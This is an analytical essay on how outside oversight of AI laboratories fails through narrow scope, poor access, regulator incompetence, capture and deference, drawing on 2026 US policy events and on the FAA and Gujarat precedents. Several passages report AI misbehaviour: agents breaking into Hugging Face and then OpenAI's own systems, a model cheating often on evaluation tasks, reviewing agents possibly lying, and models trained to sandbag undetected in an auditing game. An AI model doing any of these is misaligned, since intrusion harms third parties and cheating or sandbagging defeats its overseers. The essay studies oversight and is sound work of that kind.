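# Limits of outside oversight of AI laboratories: regulatory incompetence, reviewer deference and checklist compliance

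## What outside oversight is meant to do and how it can fail

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon, and decide whether to release them based partly on the results. Many also publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangers the company tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Outside oversight means that people who do not work for the company check its tests, framework and conduct.

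Other industries have long used outside inspection. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed a person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, offer as a model for AI. In AI the practice is only a few years old, and until 2026 it depended largely on the companies' consent. It became a political issue in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In late September executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

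### Why the companies' own claims need checking

The most obvious reason for outside oversight is that an AI company knows far more about its own work than anyone else does. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that even inside the company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects often cannot tell whether their colleagues are following the safety framework.

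Self-assessment would be weak even if it were fully public. A developer may not understand the risks of what it has built, and the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that is racing to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. OpenAI acknowledges at least the first problem. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it gave blind spots as a reason for inviting outside testers.

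More disclosure by AI companies would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found the industry opaque in key areas and recommended more disclosure and independent evaluation. But some of the information outsiders need should stay secret. A full account of how a company tests whether its models help with biological weapons might also help someone trying to get round the safeguards. So somebody has to read such material in confidence and give the public a conclusion it can rely on.

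Companies also differ a good deal. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which the institute regards as a leader in AI safety regulation. This is only one company, but its result is a small reason not to treat the existence of rules as evidence of safety.

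Outside review also creates risks. Reviewers who learn a company's security arrangements may leak or misuse them, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A review that wrongly finds no problems may be worse, because the company, its customers and the government can all become less careful as a result.

### Who can do the checking

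Regulators have unique powers to demand documents, impose penalties and go to court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and inspecting labs beforehand requires people who can run tests and read training records. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep such people.

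Government testing institutes exist to supply that skill. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Unlike regulators, they did this with the developers' agreement.

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of commercial auditor. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on compliance experience and low on knowledge of frontier AI, and specialist AI evaluators the reverse. Consultancies, law firms and security auditors also scored low on AI. They suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator comes from Accenture, a consultancy. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside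 a developer with continuing access to its systems, records and staff. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted.

The specialist evaluators are mostly small, and several are non-profits. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes founded the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should be developing safety tests. METR began by testing models and has since moved on to assessing the companies themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its staff assessed the risk from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research studies whether a model might secretly work against its developer. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let both groups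 into its laboratories.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of auditing in nine industry settings, treats public bodies as more independent but less flexible than private ones. Auditors chosen by the company can add capacity quickly, but they have a motive to be lenient because they want the company to choose them again.

### What a review can ask

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheats counted as failures, 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours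 if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own safety framework requires. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these audits for certain online platforms and search engines, and the big accounting firms carry them out. At an AI developer, the auditor would look for proof that the company kept each promise in its safety framework. This is easy but worthless when a promise is worded so that the company can't break it. For example, Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework as saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which it complies with whether or not it consults anyone.

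An adequacy assessment judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough, regardless of what its framework requires. In May 2026, METR (2026) published such an assessment of the part of an Anthropic risk report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were coarse, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before automating it entirely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A compliance auditor might have checked only that Anthropic had produced the report it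 promised.

### How a hazard comes to light, or does not

An outside review will reveal a serious fault in a developer's safeguards only if the fault falls within the review's scope and the reviewer has access to the evidence, recognises what it means and reports the fault. Accountants have long used a shorter version of this list. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. According to *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, this is one of the two most cited definitions. Splitting discovery into scope, access and recognition is useful because each fails in a different way.

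All of these came up in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

An outside review can fail because its scope is too narrow. In METR's review, OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would help, and whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR disclosed all of this, but a hasty reader could still mistake careful answers to seven questions for a verdict on the company. A checklist narrows scope more permanently, because someone has to write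 it before anyone knows what the next danger will look like. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not a checklist exercise, but it shows the same problem. METR published it 11 days before OpenAI launched the test runs that led to the attack, and about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that the evaluation did not cover.

METR depended on OpenAI for data because it could not draw it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR estimated that the agents in its final data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR ended up with good access within the agreed scope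 because OpenAI chose to provide it. Other reviewers have had worse access. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, states that 20 or more are often needed.

Oversight can also fail when a reviewer has the evidence but doesn't recognize it, though "incompetence" is a harsh word for some of these failures. In METR's review, many of the transcripts were as long as several books, and the team left most of the reading to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These agents overlooked data, made up differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. METR is among the most experienced reviewers, and a regulator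 without technical staff starts well behind it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

Oversight can fail when reviewers report their findings. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. In a footnote to the same document, the researchers wrote that they knew they might make companies less willing to invite investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. Such pressure leads to reviewer deference when a reviewer softens, omits or does not pursue a finding because they depend on the company for money, access or future work. Deference need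 not involve lying. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful if they want the companies to let them back in.

A contract can also prevent a willing reviewer from publishing a finding. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may at least say so.

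### What a clean report is worth: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the steps combine. Each of 1,000 reviewed companies has a 10% prior chance of a serious deficiency, so 100 have one. We assume that the steps succeed or fail independently and that reviewers never raise a false alarm.

If each step succeeds half the time, 50 of the 100 deficiencies fall within scope. Reviewers can reach the evidence for 25 of those, recognise 12.5 and report 6.25. The other 93.75 deficient companies receive a clean report, and so do the 900 sound ones. The chance that a company with a clean report has a serious deficiency is therefore 93.75 out of 993.75, or about 9.4%, compared with 10% before the review.

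Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of having a deficiency, and a review reports a share *d* of the deficiencies that exist and no false ones. After a clean report, the chance that the laboratory has a deficiency is 0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

| Success at each step | Deficiencies reported | Chance of a deficiency after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at all four | 6.25% | 9.4% |
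| 90% at three, 50% at one | 36% | 6.6% |
| 90% at all four | 66% | 3.7% |
| 100% at three, 0% at one | 0% | 10% |

Reviewers who succeeded 90% of the time at every step would still miss a third of the deficiencies. To reduce that share to 1%, each step would have to succeed almost 98% of the time. The bottom row matters most for policy, because even a brilliant and fearless reviewer with access to every document adds nothing if the hazard is out of scope. Money spent on the strongest step may therefore be wasted.

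The least realistic assumption is probably that the steps succeed or fail independently. A company that narrows the scope of a review is likely to ration documents as well. For the same average success rate at each step, this clustering raises the total found. If every review either succeeded at every step or failed at every step, half of the deficiencies would be found instead of 6.25%. But the misses would then be concentrated at the least cooperative companies, which is a bad place to miss deficiencies. False alarms, if they occur, make a clean report slightly less reassuring still.

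The arithmetic also leaves out deterrence. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and a company may repair a fault because a reviewer is coming. A review can therefore do good even when its clean report, which is usually all the public sees, carries almost no information.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In the best-known version of the idea, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Capture is distinct from incompetence, though people often confuse the two, and either can occur without the other. A captured regulator may understand a danger and deliberately avoid asking about it, while an incompetent but impartial one may miss the danger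 because it doesn't know what to ask. Either will issue a report that finds no problems, and an outsider who has only the report cannot tell whether capture or incompetence produced it.

The distinction matters because fixing one failure can worsen the other. The obvious way to fix incompetence is to hire people who have built frontier models, but most of them come from the companies under review. Some hold shares they cannot yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie note of assessors, and some may want to return to their old employers. Excluding them protects impartiality but leaves the regulator without the expertise it needs. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit work, which would reduce the conflict of interest but make qualified staff even harder to find.

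Deference is narrower than capture. It can occur in a single review, by an organisation that has no general sympathy with the industry but needs access again next year. Capture develops across an institution over time and can affect the rules, including those on what reviewers may look at.

Checklist compliance means that a company meets the documented requirements of a rule without reducing the danger the rule was written for. This can happen without anyone being biased or ignorant. An honest and able auditor can correctly certify such a company, because the auditor is asked only whether it met the requirements. Legal compulsion may make this more likely. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan replies, in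 effect, that voluntary testing can also be done for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

### Who should do it

There are four positions on how AI laboratories should be overseen. Advocates of public inspection want regulators to employ their own engineers and have the legal power to compel evidence. Advocates of licensing want government to set the standards and approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess developers. Others favour evaluators invited by the companies, because companies can grant access immediately, while legislation to require it might take years. Sceptics of auditing doubt that any reviewer can reliably certify these systems as safe, and prefer measures that do not depend on a favourable audit, such as liability for harm or firm limits on what companies may build.

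## Public regulators with technical staff of their own

Advocates of public inspection care most about who the inspector answers to. A regulator isn't hired by the companies it inspects, so a company that dislikes the findings can't switch to a more lenient inspector. A regulator can also hold legal powers that no contractor has, including the power to keep a product off the market. If it fails, legislators can summon its head to explain why.

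Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, rejected a safety regime that "depends on which CEO is in charge" and noted that drug companies must run clinical trials under a Food and Drug Administration framework. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that decisions about AI safety "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The same story compares AI with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls before publishing the results and setting national standards.

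At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts part of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is statutory and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the time, Anthropic was objecting to the government's recent decision to block one of its own deployments.

The main objection is that governments can't understand what they would be regulating. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. His essay opens with a disclaimer that it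 does not give OpenAI's views, so he appears to work there now. OpenAI had a direct commercial interest in the policy he was criticising.

This objection conflates two problems. A government may lack people who understand frontier models, or it may have them but stop them from doing their jobs. The United States had both problems in 2026, and the second did more of the visible damage.

### The American record in 2026

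CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had shown that it could do good technical work. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers combined the holes with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

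In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and dropped him within days. A department official gave no reason beyond a change of direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. If that is right, Burns was removed because of experience that qualified him for the job.

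His replacement, Chris Fall, had held senior posts at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. Fall resigned in July after three months, although an official told reporters that the appointment had always been an interim one (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. By November, CAISI still had no permanent director and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

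On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI new models for security testing before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

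President Trump signed that order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several departments to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not mention CAISI, and its benchmark does not cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

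According to the Hindustan Times story, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but it was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. By early July it was testing OpenAI's newest model. Ball's claim that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of this period under a stop-work order that barred them even from talking to other agencies is therefore probably too strong. Work may have stopped altogether for some weeks, but there is much better evidence for a ban on publication.

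### Restrictions without a published standard

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to restrict two models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an export-control directive addressed to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

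The government's reasons were vague. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. It understood the real worry to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in this case by asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's staff reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

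Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But it also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A competent public tester could have told everyone who was right, but the White House had told CAISI, the obvious candidate, not to publish.

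The restrictions ended almost as abruptly. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again, though Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. According to DW, Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, but it's hard to see how anybody would show that a company had broken that promise.

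OpenAI faced a milder intervention in late June, when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

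That official cited the June order, which is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing it is supposed to be. It provides only that nothing in one section of the order authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. This leaves other legal powers untouched, including the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Ball had argued from the start that the voluntary scheme would amount to compulsory licensing in practice. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

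Ball also predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. The prediction proved wrong within a fortnight, when officials let both companies go ahead. In one way this makes the record worse, because the government neither held to a cautious rule nor published the rule it was applying, so the next developer to ask would have learned little from either case. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and damaging to safety and governance worldwide.

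The restrictions on release also would not have prevented the year's worst known incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

This is strong evidence against trusting the American government as a regulator in its present form. It is weaker evidence that governments can't understand AI, because officials chose to remove Burns and silence CAISI, and other officials could choose differently. Defenders of private oversight can fairly answer that public bodies are vulnerable to such choices, and that a change of attitude in the White House can undo years of hiring. In November AP reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or mute findings, while others thought it might bring the unit more prominence and money.

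### Money and people

CAISI gets $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. The British institute has reported funding of £66 million a year, which is consistent with AP's comparison. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while AP calls CAISI tiny and reports that people have been leaving.

Salaries explain less of the gap than one might expect. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000. That is high for the civil service but close to the 2025 cap of $195,200 on the ordinary US federal pay scale. Frontier developers can pay experienced researchers several times either figure. Britain competes partly by hiring in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco, and partly by offering interesting work and early access to models.

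The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to compare with the other two because it also promotes European AI and coordinates the wider AI Act. It had more than 125 staff in 2025 and started with a budget of €46.5 million, but only some of its people work on the dangers of the most capable models. It hires many specialists as contract staff on the Commission's normal pay scales. In 2025 it offered outside contractors about €9 million to help evaluate models, which suggests it did not expect to do all the testing itself. Unlike the other two bodies, it is a regulator, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand evidence and impose fines.

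They also publish different kinds of work. The AI Office has mostly produced rules and guidance, including a code of practice for developers. CAISI published comparisons of models, including a critical assessment of China's DeepSeek in 2025, until the White House stopped it. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended. The British institute regularly publishes research and offers free software, Inspect, that other testers use to run evaluations.

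### Britain as the counterexample

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can understand frontier AI. It began in 2023 as a taskforce led by a technology investor, with £100 million in funding and direct access to the prime minister. It recruited senior people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it got time on a national supercomputer.

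The institute described tests of more than 30 models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its staff had found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The time an expert needed to find one for requests about biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A single company could not easily have produced this comparison, because it would have needed its rivals' cooperation. Both sides of the argument could use the results, which showed that safeguards were improving quickly but could still be bypassed in every system tested.

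But the institute isn't a regulator. It can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and it doesn't certify models as safe. Companies don't pay it, but it depends on their goodwill, and its staff must know that a company could give them less time with its next model.

It is uncertain whether the institute would stay as capable if Parliament gave it the powers it lacks. Developers may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them, and some researchers who enjoy finding flaws in models may not want to spend their days preparing evidence for a tribunal. But a developer that wanted to hide something could refuse to cooperate with the present institute. The British case shows that governments can hire competent people, but no country has yet demonstrated that it can combine this level of skill with legal power over the companies.

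### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

A regulator can also start with expertise and lose it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, traces the failure.

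American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing selected and paid the employees who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first intended to delegate about a third of the MAX's certification plans, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

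The crashes involved a piece of flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. Information about it failed to reach the FAA at several points:

1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.
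2. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees who acted for the FAA agreed to this.
3. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.
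4. That March a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed was unaware of the redesign.

FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. By then the agency had certified the aircraft and hundreds were in service.

The FAA had clever engineers, but it had arranged its work so that they no longer saw the details, and it relied on the company to point out what was new and needed a closer look. Such delegation is dangerous when a technology changes quickly, because a regulator can only decide what is safe to delegate if it already understands the system. Congress followed roughly this reasoning in December 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features before checking the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react.

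More experts would not have solved everything, though. The committee also reported that several FAA specialists objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but their managers sided with Boeing. In the previous section's terms, that looks more like capture or deference than incompetence. Managers at an AI regulator could also overrule excellent engineers.

### Why more inspections did little in Gujarat

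One response to weak oversight is to hire more inspectors and send them out more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Some of the same researchers had already run an experiment there on how private pollution auditors' pay affects what they report.

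The inspection experiment covered 960 industrial plants over two years. The researchers chose half at random for extra inspections and left the others to the regulator's usual practice. The extra visits roughly doubled the inspection rate, and the regulator had no discretion over which plants received them. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly, and average pollution did not clearly fall.

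Where the extra inspectors went explains the result. Left to itself, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. It also reserved costly penalties, such as closing a plant, mostly for extreme polluters. Inspectors on random visits found fewer of those and many plants that were only modestly over the limit, which had little reason to fear such penalties. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

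The numbers won't apply to AI, where a regulator would inspect a handful of companies rather than hundreds of factories. Inspectors would instead have to choose what to examine within each company, among thousands of experiments, models and logs. An inspector who understands the work can follow a suspicion rather than work through a fixed schedule of documents and spend most of the time on things that are fine.

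Gujarat's regulator could choose where to inspect, but the pollution limits were public, so every plant could know them in advance. In June 2026, US officials exercised discretion over the standard itself. The experiment is evidence for discretion over where to inspect, but not over the standard.

### Remedies

Governments could pay technical staff more by taking them off the ordinary civil service scale. This would help, but no government will match the shares a frontier developer can offer, and better pay does not guarantee better work. In 2002 Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the normal federal scale. Over the next few years its staff examined Bernard Madoff's firm more than once and missed his enormous fraud. Its inspector general later blamed inexperienced staff who had failed to confirm with outside parties that Madoff's supposed trades had taken place.

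Secondments, in which a company or university lends a specialist to the government, are quicker, but a person who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. The government can reduce this problem by having secondees test only the models of their employer's competitors, though they may then be too harsh or learn trade secrets. It can also use company staff only to explain their systems and never to judge them. OpenAI's experts in Washington seem to have had that role in July. Explaining can turn into judging when the testers need the company's people to make sense of what they find, and the FAA's experience suggests that this risk needs close attention.

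Barring everyone who has worked in industry would be worse, and the Burns affair shows that a government can impose such a bar by accident.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warns in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to AI chips can do the research that would hold laboratories to account. He notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked unpaid and used $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. A regulator with its own computing capacity could develop tests and repeat published experiments without asking for credits. It would still need the developer's permission, or a legal power, to examine a secret model.

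Expert panels are cheap and can bring in people who would not take a government job. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. On the same panel as Frazier, the economist Johannes Bauer called for a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress defunded it in 1995. Panels are better suited to questions of judgement, such as where to set a threshold, than to investigations, which require weeks of reading logs that most professors don't have time for alongside their jobs.

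None of these measures would have prevented what happened to CAISI, which needed protection from its own government more than it needed another pay band. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write CAISI into law as a permanent part of NIST, MeriTalk reports. That would make the unit harder to abolish, but it would not stop an administration from dismissing its director or suppressing its reports. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish reports, except for details that would help attackers, would do more. The fixed term would also make it harder to remove a director who was bad at the job, but that seems acceptable given that three people led CAISI in four months.

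### What would show that a regulator is competent

The number of inspections is a poor measure, as Gujarat showed, and praise from the companies isn't much better. OpenAI has urged the government to give CAISI more resources, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit could do sophisticated testing. He may well be right, but a developer would also have reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to the National Security Agency. Stigler's theory of capture predicts that industries will ask for regulators that suit them.

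Finding serious faults that the developer had missed is better evidence, and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is a good example, but nobody knows how many faults the testers overlooked. To estimate that, someone has to plant faults and count how many the regulator finds. The share it finds would be a direct estimate of how well its staff recognise a problem when they have the evidence in front of them.

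The British institute has run a version of this test on its own methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team secretly trained some models to deliberately underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Studying the models' answers failed because the first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones convincingly. A little extra training on correct answers revealed hidden abilities, but it also raised false alarms because it sometimes improved models that had not been trained to underperform. The result is discouraging about the state of the science, but it is encouraging that the institute ran a test it could fail and published the failure.

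A regulator with real powers should also leave a record that outsiders can use to judge its accuracy. Before a release, it could state which dangerous tasks it expects the model to be able to do and how long it expects the safeguards to hold. Later events would show how often it was right. When it blocks a model, it could publish the standard it applied and enough of the evidence for other experts to dispute the decision. The Commerce Department blocked Fable on 12 June and lifted the block on 30 June, and without the department's evidence, outsiders can't tell which decision was the mistake.

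## Private verifiers licensed by government

Advocates of licensing accept that governments lack people who understand frontier AI, and they don't expect this to change soon. They want government to decide how much risk is acceptable and private specialists to check whether companies meet that standard. A private verifier could pay market salaries, and the White House could not silence it by dismissing its director. But officials would still grant the licences, so the scheme would reduce the dependence on government without ending it.

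### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known case for this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislators know too little to turn public demands into technical rules, and that an industry which regulates itself does not answer to the public. Their alternative has five steps:

1. Government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk.
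2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. Every AI company must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the outcome.
5. Government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

Requiring AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators creates a market, which gives those regulators a reason to invest in better tests. A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect sabotage by an AI model could win every AI company in the country as a client, while a civil servant who made the same discovery would gain little from it.

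The threat of losing their licence is supposed to stop private regulators from competing for clients by being lenient. This works only if government can tell when a regulator's clients are falling short, which is fairly easy when the harm is factory smoke but very hard when it is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, proposed a softer version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies could choose whether to seek certification from a private body that the government had authorised. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, has written model state legislation under which verification is also voluntary. It hopes that verification will help the safest products win customers.

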